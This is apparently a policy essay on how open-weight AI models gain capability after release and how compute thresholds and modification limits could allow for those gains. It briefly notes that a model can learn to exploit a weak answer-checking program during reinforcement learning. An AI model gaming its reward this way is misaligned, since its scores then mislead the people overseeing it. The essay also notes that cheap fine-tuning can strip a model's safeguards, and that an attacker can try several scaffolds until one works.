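People can improve a released model by training it further, training it on a stronger model's outputs, spending more computation on each answer, or building better scaffolding. Both kinds of training produce a derivative, while the other two methods do not change the weights.

Further training can work like the original training, but on new text. Reinforcement learning does not even need worked answers, only questions whose answers a program can check. In the version that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model writes 16 answers to each question and a program gives each one a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

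advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, then moves on to new questions. Further training can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

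In distillation, someone sends hard questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, records its reasoning and answers, and trains the weaker model to predict that text token by token. The teacher can also be a closed model.

A user can apply more computation to each answer by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning first, or by running it many times on the same question and taking the most common answer or the one a second program rates highest. Running a model 64 times takes about 64 times as much computation as running it once.

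A programming scaffold is software that usually runs a model in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools, the model outputs a command, and the scaffold runs the command and sends back the result. This continues until the model submits a solution or time runs out. Programmers can improve the results by adding better tools for searching and editing files, or by having the model summarise its earlier steps when the record of them gets too long.

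### Converting gains into training compute

Ten extra points on a maths test are hard to compare with ten on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement an enhancement gives. The calculation has four steps:

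1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide: CEG = C′ / C.

The third step is the difficult one, because the larger model may not exist. Davidson and colleagues usually looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one. For example, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and submitted the one that a trained checker rated highest. It outscored a 175-billion-parameter version that took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the CEG was more than 26.

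Where no such pair existed, they sometimes assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. In one case, roughly 200 times more compute raised a maths score by 20 points, while a better way of training the checker raised it by 8. The CEG of the better checker was therefore:

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The table gives some of their other estimates.

| Enhancement | CEG | One-off cost, as a share of original training compute | Cost per answer, compared with before |
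|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | The same |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| A scaffold that explores several possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | The same |
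| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% | The same |

Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a CEG above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training compute.

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, and researchers tend to present a new method on the tests where it does best. When the team recalculated the gain from step-by-step prompting with a different set of models, they got a much lower figure. A high CEG can also mean that extra training compute barely helps on a particular test, rather than that the enhancement helps a lot. The straight-line assumption gave one pair of maths enhancements a CEG of 1,200,000, which should not be taken literally. Some comparisons make no sense, because a model without a web browser cannot look anything up, however much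 compute was used to train it.

Developers have since built several of these enhancements into their models. In 2023 users had to ask a model to reason step by step, but companies now train models to do so unprompted. A regulator who multiplied a 2026 model's training compute by the 2023 factors would therefore count some gains twice. The newer evidence is mostly before-and-after scores.

### Training older models to reason

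Of the well-documented cases, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the least compute. The team started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. They collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and free of formatting errors. Training the model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At MIRI's rate of 10^22 FLOP per week for 16 H100s, that is about 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

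The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50%. The researchers then raised it to 56.7% by making the model spend more computation on each answer. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, their software inserted the word "Wait" instead, after which the model often corrected a mistake. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the total improvement was from 8 right answers to 17. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the gain was smaller, from 49.0% to 59.6%.

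Much of the improvement depended on choosing the examples well. A model trained on a random 1,000 from the same pool scored only 36.7% on AIME. A model trained on all 59,000 scored 53.3%, one problem more than the model trained on the selected 1,000 solved without the extra reasoning time, but its training took 394 chip-hours instead of 7.

DeepSeek used far more compute for its reasoning model, though still little compared with the original training. It applied reinforcement learning, without worked examples, to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is DeepSeek-V3 before any post-training. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when it answered each problem 16 times and its most common answer was counted. The run had 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers. If every answer had been the maximum length DeepSeek allowed, generating the answers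 and training on them would have taken about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. The actual figure was presumably lower.

The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Further rounds of training produced DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8%. DeepSeek then used R1's examples to train smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 800,000 of them reached 72.6%, well above s1's score, but it used 800 times as many examples as s1.

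Even the small Llama 3.1 8B improved a great deal after release. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia's paper on its reasoning models, reports that the original scored 25.3% on GPQA Diamond, about what guessing would produce. DeepSeek's distilled version scored 49.0% and Nvidia's version 54.1%. With its reasoning mode switched off, Nvidia's model fell to 39.4% on GPQA Diamond, and from 47.1% to zero on a set of 15 maths problems. At least in maths, then, the gain came from further training and longer answers together, so it would be a mistake to add up a separate gain for each.

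### The same models under newer methods

To measure what better methods add by themselves, researchers have to keep the model fixed while the methods change. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) did this with four small open-weight models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters that had been through only their main training. An AI agent had ten hours on a single H100 to improve one of the models on one of seven tests, which covered maths, science, coding, tool use, medical advice and creative writing.

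The untouched models averaged 7.5%, and in March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average to 23.2%. Some of this gain was not new ability, because the untouched models often failed by giving answers in the wrong format. Showing them a few solved examples raised their average to 18.1%.

By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported an average of 39.0% with the same four models and ten hours. The agent was the open-weight GLM-5.2, running in a scaffold that takes ideas from a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time. In an ordinary coding scaffold, GLM-5.2 scored 31.7%. In March, older open-weight agents had produced no improvement, with averages of 7.5% for GLM-4.7 and 7.2% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

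The companies that made the four small models had also post-trained them, and those official versions averaged 51.1%. Each official version has to handle every subject, while the agents produced a separate copy for each test. TrainExplorer beat the official versions on only one of the seven tests, scoring 92% against 85% at calling software functions correctly. The agents were mostly catching up with what experts had already done with the same weights.

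Companies have made large gains with much bigger open-weight models. Anysphere's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company adapted Kimi K2.5 to specialise in programming. Anysphere first added knowledge by training the model on a large collection of text, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The model's score on CursorBench, a test Anysphere compiled from its own engineers' work, rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. The improvement on other kinds of work was probably smaller, because Anysphere wrote the test and trained the model in the same scaffold its customers use.

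Kimi K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot announced it about three months after the original. Few others have the chips, data and staff to do the same, but anyone who had them could have started from the same published weights.

### How much scaffolding adds

The most direct test of scaffolding on open-weight models comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models on the same 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. One, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

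| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold hardly mattered for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but both scored so close to 100% that a better scaffold had little room to help. It mattered more for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, while Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 in each of the three scaffolds. Kimi K3 also used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, so someone with a fixed budget could attempt about twice as many tasks by switching from mini-swe-agent to Pi.

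The choice of scaffold makes a larger difference on older tests that leave more room for improvement. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a 15-point spread for Kimi K2 Thinking on a test of real software bugs when only the scaffold changed. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median spread of 15.6 points among models submitted to a public leaderboard in more than one scaffold. Most of these models were closed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest spread, solving 168 of 500 tasks in its worst scaffold and 317 in its best. Some of the spread is noise, since repeated submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points.

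To measure how much a model has gained since release, a regulator would need to compare its performance with the best scaffold available at release and with the best one a year or two later. The spread between scaffolds doesn't measure that gain, because the worst scaffold may simply be a bad one. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), for example, one scaffold came last for all three closed models tested.

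Average scores can also understate how much scaffolding can help. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. An attacker trying to break into a particular network could therefore try several scaffolds and would need only one to work.

### Why the gains do not multiply

Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining enhancements aimed at the same task gives a much smaller gain than the product of the factors in their table, because such enhancements often fix the same mistakes. For step-by-step reasoning (9), a larger teacher (10) and the best of 100 solutions (26), that product is more than 2,300.

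One example in the survey is AlphaCode, a programming model from 2022. Its developers added six enhancements in sequence to a one-billion-parameter version, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the six accounted for all of the net gain, and three slightly lowered the score. All six together improved performance about as much as 6 times more training compute would have, and many single enhancements in the survey did at least as well.

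The gains from extra computation per answer also level off. Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 reason for longer by repeatedly inserting "Wait", but its score flattened out by the sixth insertion, and the model sometimes fell into repetitive loops. Running the original Qwen model up to 64 times per problem and taking the most common answer never matched s1's score, so extra computation could not replace the training.

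Improving a model's reasoning adds little to its factual knowledge. Between R1-Zero and the finished R1, the competitive programming rating of DeepSeek's model rose from 1444 to 2029, but its score on a test of short factual questions stayed at about 30%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of 14 reasoning models. The likely reason is that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the main training run, as Casper and colleagues note. Longer reasoning will not supply a fact about a virus that the model never learned. A search tool might, and so might further training on enough specialist text, which is how Anysphere added knowledge of code.

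Reinforcement learning is also limited by the quality of the program that checks the answers. DeepSeek says that such programs are hard to build for tasks like writing, and that a model can learn to exploit a poor one. Even a reliable check is evidently not enough. OpenAI's reinforcement learning on hacking challenges barely improved gpt-oss, although hacking would seem easier to improve than laboratory biology because a program can tell at once whether an attack succeeded.

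How much a model can improve after release also depends on the original model. Muennighoff and colleagues think that 1,000 examples were enough because Qwen's main training had already included a great deal of reasoning, which their examples merely activated. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from s1. DeepSeek likewise credits the mathematics and code in DeepSeek-V3's training data, and it admits that some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Weaker models have less to activate, and in the studies that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, small models struggled to learn to use tools and gained less from step-by-step prompts than large ones did.

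Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. If it only improves reliability, testers could discover most of what a model might later do by giving it many attempts at each task today. But during Anysphere's training of Composer 2, the model's best score across several attempts rose along with its average score. The best score should have stayed flat if the model had only become more consistent. This is one company's experience with one kind of work, but it suggests that repeated attempts may not reveal everything a model could later do.

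### Would gains slow under a ban?

The regime Barnett describes would restrict research that makes general AI more capable. He thinks governments would need such restrictions for a halt to last more than a few months. They could enforce the restrictions by keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This may be practical for frontier research, because fairly few people can advance it.

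It would be much less practical for scaffolding. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of Dan and colleagues' tasks with mini-swe-agent, which is advertised as a 100-line program. Anyone who can program can write something similar at home, and much of the work is hard to distinguish from ordinary software development. Research restrictions would probably stop companies and universities from publishing better scaffolds, which would slow their spread, but people would keep improving them privately.

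A ban would limit distillation more than other methods of improvement, because student models seldom outperform their teachers. On AIME 2024, s1 scored 56.7% and its teacher, Gemini, scored 60.0%, while the Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% and R1 scored 79.8%. Davidson and colleagues note that distillation cannot improve the largest models, which have no larger model to learn from. If a ban froze the closed models, the best open-weight models could gain little more from distilling them, since by Raschka's measure they are only about three months behind.

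Smaller models have much more room to improve, and the models whose outputs they are trained on can be open-weight. A later version of s1 was trained on reasoning from the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Withdrawing the models that produced the training data would not end this kind of training, because people have already saved and published their outputs. Muennighoff and colleagues released their 1,000 worked examples, which are far easier to keep than a terabyte of weights.

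Reinforcement learning does not require a teacher model. DeepSeek says it requires hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough compute, and a ban would mainly limit the compute. Under MIRI's draft, a training run like R1-Zero's would probably need approval, while someone could repeat s1's hundreds of times without it. Limits on chips would also restrict how long people outside inspected facilities could run a large model on each problem.

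Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. TrainExplorer is an early and modest example, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 post-trained other models. Those models were far smaller than GLM-5.2, so the result does not show that an open-weight model can improve itself. The agent also relied on human research. In a trial with one of the four models, the average fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the planning stage that consults the library of papers. A ban might keep new papers out of that library, but it would not remove the 300 already there.

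Models would most likely improve for a while as people applied methods published before the ban to models that had not yet had them, and then improve much more slowly. Small models would gain the most. Some enhancements, such as generating many answers and choosing the most common one, are probably one-off gains with little room for improvement. Davidson and colleagues expect more improvement from better tools, training data and agent scaffolds. But they observe that many enhancements started to work only once models were large enough, and a ban would stop models from getting larger.

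## How can a threshold allow for later gains?

Lawmakers can allow for later gains by setting the threshold below the level they fear, or by limiting how far anyone may change a model that stays legal. The lower threshold matters more, because some of the largest gains come from training runs too small for any of the proposed limits on modification to stop, and others don't change the model's parameters.

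### A margin below the danger line

Suppose a regulator has decided how capable a model must be before the public should not hold it. Call this level the danger line. A model could then stay legal only if:

present level + gain expected while it stays legal + test error < danger line

This version suits test scores, which rise by points. Gains in training compute are factors, so there the regulator would multiply:

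training compute × expected gain × error factor < danger line

The danger line is then measured in effective FLOP, which is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that later gets a 20-fold gain has 2 × 10^25 effective FLOP.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose danger begins at 10^26 effective FLOP, and ignore errors for the moment. If the regulator expects a 20-fold gain, the threshold for keeping a model is 10^26 ÷ 20, or 5 × 10^24. If the regulator expects a 100-fold gain, it is 10^24.

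| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective FLOP after a 20-fold gain | Effective FLOP after a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^25 (keep) | 9.3 × 10^25 (keep) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 (keep) | 1.2 × 10^26 (withdraw) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^25 (keep) | 3.3 × 10^26 (withdraw) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 4.9 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^25 (keep) | 4.9 × 10^26 (withdraw) |
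| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 (withdraw) | 5.8 × 10^26 (withdraw) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^26 (withdraw) | 9.7 × 10^26 (withdraw) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^26 (withdraw) | 3.8 × 10^27 (withdraw) |

With no allowance for later gains, all seven models would stay. A 20-fold allowance would remove the three largest, and a 100-fold allowance would leave only Phi-4.

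Allowing for errors in the compute estimates tightens the rule further. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act accept developers' estimates of training compute if they are accurate to within 30%. A regulator who assumed that every figure was 30% too low would use an error factor of 1.3. With the smaller allowance for later gains, the threshold would drop to about 3.8 × 10^24, and gpt-oss-120B would fail. With the larger allowance, it would drop to about 7.7 × 10^23, and Phi-4 would also fail.

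This example assumes that the developers of all seven models used equally good methods, which they did not. A regulator would do better to apply the margin to test scores. Suppose, again only for illustration, that danger begins at 165 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that models will gain 10 points while they stay legal, and that the regulator allows 4 points for error. Models would then have to score below 151. DeepSeek-V4-Pro (149) would stay legal, while GLM-5.2 (152) and Kimi K3 (157) would be banned. If the expected gain were 15 points, the limit would be 146 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be banned too.

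### How large a gain to expect

Most of the single enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some to more than a 20-fold increase, so an allowance of 20 is not excessive. The case for an allowance of 100 rests mainly on using more computation for each answer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of inference usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. In maths and coding, it estimates that extra inference can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute, but only with 100,000 to a million times as much inference.

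A regulator who allowed for the largest of these savings would set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP and have to withdraw even Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. But very few people could pay a million times the normal cost of an answer, and an AI ban that restricted large clusters would reduce that number further. The regulator should therefore allow only for gains that a plausible attacker could afford, as it should in a capability test.

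The gain also depends on what people have already done to the model. DeepSeek-V3-Base had much hidden ability in maths at release, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 already includes much of that improvement. Using the same margin for later gains would be too lenient towards the first or too harsh on the second. Regulators can reduce the problem by testing models more thoroughly. If testers have fine-tuned a model and tried several scaffolds, the margin has to cover only methods that nobody has found yet.

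For models built from other models, for example by distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a different correction, in which regulators multiply training compute by up to about 10 to allow for the compute saved. Phi-4, which Microsoft trained heavily on text from other models, would then count as 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But Phi-4 scores 131 on Epoch AI's index, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 149. The correction is reasonable for dealing with a developer trying to dodge a compute threshold, but it's too crude for deciding which released models to delete. A test score already reflects whatever a model learned from other models.

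### When nobody knows the danger line

The danger line is even harder to estimate than the gain. The table below shows the threshold for different guesses, and how many of eleven open-weight models it would withdraw. The eleven are those with known training compute in the earlier comparison of compute limits, from Phi-4 to Llama 3.1 405B.

| Danger begins at (effective FLOP) | Threshold with a 20-fold gain | Models withdrawn | Threshold with a 100-fold gain | Models withdrawn |
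|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 5 × 10^23 | 11 | 10^23 | 11 |
| 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 4 | 10^24 | 10 |
| 10^27 | 5 × 10^25 | 0 | 10^25 | 2 |

Carefully estimating later gains is of little use if the level at which a model becomes dangerous is a guess. A guess that is ten times too low or too high could lead a regulator to withdraw every existing model or none.

One response is to put the uncertainty into the rule. Suppose a regulator thinks the danger line is equally likely to be at any power of ten between 10^25 and 10^28, including fractional powers. With a 20-fold gain, the chance that a model will cross it is then:

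log10(20 × training compute ÷ 10^25) ÷ 3

That gives 9% for Phi-4, 27% for DeepSeek-V3 and 63% for Llama 3.1 405B. The uncertainty is so large that even a government willing to accept a 5% chance would have to set the threshold at about 7 × 10^23 and withdraw all eleven models. Withdrawing Llama 3.1 405B would be hard to defend, because people have been using and modifying it since July 2024 without a catastrophe.

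If the public has used a strong model for some time without disaster, the danger line is probably above that model's present level. A regulator could use that level in place of the unknown line and keep only models that should remain below it even after they improve. If Kimi K3 (157) were the reference, with 10 points allowed for later gains and 4 for error, models would have to score below 143. The regulator would keep Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120B, both at 141, and exclude Kimi K2.5 (148). It would also exclude Kimi K3 itself, because that model will improve too.

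MIRI reasons similarly about new training. It hopes the unacceptable level is above the best existing model but does not know how far above, so it recommends keeping new models below today's frontier.

The approach has two weaknesses. Moonshot released Kimi K3 only in July 2026, and a few quiet months are weak evidence, especially if attackers have not yet learned to use the model well. Quiet months are also better evidence about the risk of catastrophe than about the danger of models in the middle band, which can do a lot of harm without causing a memorable disaster. For those models, a regulator would need to look at actual crimes and accidents.

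### Three limits on modification

A threshold could leave a smaller margin for later gains if a limit on modification prevented some of them. Proposals and existing rules set very different limits. The table applies three of these limits to DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The times assume sixteen H100s running at full capacity, the largest cluster that MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored.

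| Rule | Further training allowed (FLOP) | Share of original compute | Time on 16 H100s | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^23 | 3% | 73 days | The training is banned |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 5.0 × 10^23 | 15% | About a year | The training counts towards a compute threshold |
| European Commission | 1.1 × 10^24 | 33% | 2.2 years | The modifier takes on a developer's legal duties |

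Only the draft by Scher and colleagues includes a ban. Inspectors must approve training runs above its lower limit of 10^22 FLOP, which is 0.3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The AI Act places duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it. The European Commission's one-third rule helps determine when somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider too. It treats a modification that uses a third of the original training compute as an indicative sign that the model's abilities, generality or risks have changed significantly. The new provider usually has to document only the modification, but if the Act classes the original model as posing systemic risk, the new provider also has to assess and reduce the risks of the modified version.

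The one-third figure appears to be unchanged since July 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gives it, and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that the guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit at first and said it might change its approach as modifications use more compute. The AI Act's rules on models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

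Pistillo and Villalobos were trying to close a different gap. A developer could train a model to just below a reporting threshold, then improve it with a large amount of fine-tuning that nobody counted. They wanted to catch this without making regulators track every small adjustment, so they looked for the smallest increase in compute that produces a detectable improvement. In data from DeepMind's work on scaling laws, a model's error in predicting text varies by about 1% for random reasons, so they required a fall of 2%. Error falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.15, so the necessary increase in compute is:

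(1 ÷ 0.98)^(1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

The calculation assumes that the extra compute is used for more of the same general training. Fine-tuning on well-chosen examples can improve a model much more per FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge this in a footnote citing a method that greatly improved a model's results on practical tasks using 0.1% to 1% of its original training compute. Their limit may well be useful for identifying disguised retraining, but it does not show that smaller changes are harmless.

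Counting the extra training also has no effect unless the model is already close to the threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, somebody would have to train DeepSeek-V3 with another 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice its original training compute, to reach it.

### Fixed or relative?

The Commission uses a share of the original compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a billion words takes ten times as many operations if the model has ten times as many active parameters. A relative limit therefore allows every model a similar amount of new data. A limit of a third of the original compute allows training on a third of the original number of tokens, or about 5 trillion each for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

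MIRI's fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP allows far more further training for some models than for others. By the standard formula, it is enough to train Qwen3-8B on about 2 trillion more tokens, DeepSeek-V3 on about 450 billion, and Llama 3.1 405B on only 41 billion.

Under an AI ban, a relative limit would give the largest allowance to the models that already used the most compute, although equal treatment is sensible for paperwork. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times what DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. A fixed limit also needs no estimate of the original compute, which nobody outside the developer has for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. When a modifier cannot know or estimate the original compute, the Commission replaces the relative limit with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other, so the same model's allowance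 could change a hundredfold depending on its legal classification.

A ban should also not copy the EU rule's exemption for original developers. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, the one-third limit applies only to outsiders, and a model remains the same model whatever its original developer does to it. Under this rule, Moonshot could use any amount of compute to post-train Kimi K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro without creating a new model. The original developer usually has the best data, staff and chips for improving a model, so a ban should restrict it at least as much as everyone else. Scher and colleagues' draft makes no exception for the developer.

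### Cheap changes and repeated ones

Some very effective changes take far less compute than any of the three limits allows. The s1 training, which almost doubled a model's score on a maths competition, took at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow about 4,000 such runs. Even R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, at no more than about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, would not exceed any of the three limits.

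Lowering the limit would not solve this. A limit of 10^19 FLOP would stop a repeat of s1, but sixteen H100s reach that in about ten minutes, and a single chip in under three hours. Inspectors could not find training runs that small. The limit would also criminalise students and small companies who adapt a model to their own documents.

A limit of 10^23 can stop a company from adding broad knowledge to an old model through months of general training. This removes some of the possible gains, mostly the expensive ones that a large organisation would make.

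People could get around a limit on single training runs by splitting the work. The training article in Scher and colleagues' draft sets its limit for each run and has no rule for adding runs together, so a hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP would total nearly 10^24 without any of them needing approval. Inspectors might argue that a series of runs on the same model is a single "computational process", which is how the draft defines a training run, but a clear rule would be safer. Sixteen H100s would need two years to complete the hundred runs, so the loophole is more useful to a group of people who each have a few chips.

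Pistillo and Villalobos avoid the problem by counting fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate". A ban could do the same by keeping a running total for each model that passes to its derivatives. If ten people in turn each added 2% of the original compute, the last version would have a total of 20%. The rule should also cover merging, in which people train several copies separately and then average the parameters. For models that may pose systemic risk, the Commission counts the compute used for all the models in a merger. Any running total depends on knowing which model each version came from, and people who modify models do not always disclose this.

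Distillation would still escape the threshold, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher model and the student's own training may be brief. Scaffolding escapes it completely. Scher and colleagues' limits on research draw on a definition of the methods used to create frontier models, and that definition also leaves out "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting".

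The margin therefore has to cover any gains that the limit on modification does not prevent. Suppose later training could give a 20-fold gain and better scaffolding another 5-fold, for a total of 100-fold. If a limit on modification cut the gain from training to 10-fold, the total would still be 50-fold, and the threshold would rise only from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24. Llama 3.1 8B would be the only model in the first table to benefit. Gains rarely multiply this neatly, but a limit that misses the cheapest changes will not allow a much smaller margin.

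### Testing again

Regular retesting would reduce the margin more. If a regulator retests models every year with the latest methods, the margin has to cover only the gains that people might make before the next test and in the time it takes to withdraw a model that fails.

Take the 20-fold gain from the example and suppose it would build up steadily over four years. With a test every year and six months for withdrawal, the margin must cover a year and a half:

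20^(1.5 ÷ 4) ≈ 3.1

The threshold would rise from 5 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and of the seven models in the first table, only Llama 3.1 405B would be banned. The steady rate is a generous assumption, since people often make the largest gains in the first months after release. A regulator could use a wider margin for new models than for older ones that many people have already tried to improve.

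Retesting works only if withdrawing a model that fails removes the danger, so it suits models that are dangerous only when widely used. If a retest shows that even a single copy of a model has become dangerous, withdrawal comes too late. For models that could become dangerous in this way, the margin should cover every gain the regulator can foresee, not just the next year's.

The regulator could also retest when something changes instead of waiting for the date. EU law, for example, lets a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP try to persuade the Commission that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer has to provide the evidence, and promises to add safeguards do not count. If the Commission agrees but the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify it again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. For open-weight models, the trigger could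 be a published method that greatly improves a similar model. The regulator would have to watch for such methods itself, because the developer may have lost interest.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any compute threshold come with a way to update it. The regulator can base those updates on retests of old models. If the models hardly improve between tests, it can safely narrow the margin. If they improve faster than expected, it can widen the margin before any of them reach the danger line.

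### Warships after 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty's rules on rebuilding battleships are the closest precedent for a limit on modifying existing models. The treaty let the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy keep a set number of existing battleships, and its drafters saw that a navy forbidden to build a new ship might rebuild an old one. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty, but for other provisions.

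Under the treaty, a navy could rebuild a retained battleship only to protect it against aircraft and submarines. The additions could weigh up to 3,000 tons, about 11% of the original weight of the American battleship Nevada. The navy could not change the side armour, or the calibre, number or general type of mounting of the main guns. An exception allowed France and Italy to fit heavier armour and larger guns.

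The treaty had no explicit rule on how high the guns could point. American naval officers wanted to raise their maximum elevation so that shells would go further, but Britain objected that this was a forbidden reconstruction. The United States eventually went ahead. When the navy rebuilt the Nevada between 1927 and 1930, it kept the same guns but doubled their maximum elevation from 15 to 30 degrees, which increased their range by almost 50%, from about 23,000 to 34,000 yards.

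Italy went further in the 1930s. It lengthened two First World War battleships, the Conte di Cavour and the Giulio Cesare, and gave them new engines and larger guns. Their speed rose from about 21 to about 27 knots. The treaty allowed Italy the larger guns, but the new engines had little to do with protection against aircraft or submarines.

The rules still had some effect. Nobody made a 1914 battleship equal to a completely new one, because the hull restricted what engineers could do, much as the original training restricts what people can do with an old model. But the navies found the improvements that the drafters had not listed. A limit on training compute would encourage the same response, and better scaffolding is the obvious counterpart to raising the guns. Enforcement would also be harder for models. The s1 team needed only 26 minutes to fine-tune its model, whereas a battleship spent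 a year or more in a dockyard, where foreign naval attachés could learn about the work.

### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

The American Clean Air Act offers better evidence, because economists have measured what owners did. Congress imposed strict pollution standards on new plants in the 1970s but largely exempted existing ones, expecting companies to replace them in time. To stop owners from renewing old plants indefinitely, it ended the exemption for any plant that had a "modification", meaning a physical or operational change that increased pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not count routine maintenance, repair and replacement as modifications. The rules for large modifications became known as New Source Review.

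Owners had a strong reason to call their work routine. Wisconsin Electric planned to replace major parts of an old coal plant at Port Washington to keep it running until 2010, and argued that the work was routine. In 1990 a federal appeals court agreed with the EPA that it was not. In 1999 the government sued seven power companies, alleging they had made major modifications to old plants over many years without the required permits or pollution controls.

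In 2000 the government also sued Duke Energy, which had replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes between 1988 and 2000. Duke argued that its plants produced no more pollution per hour than before. But the repairs let the plants run for more hours, so total pollution could rise. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could count emissions per year.

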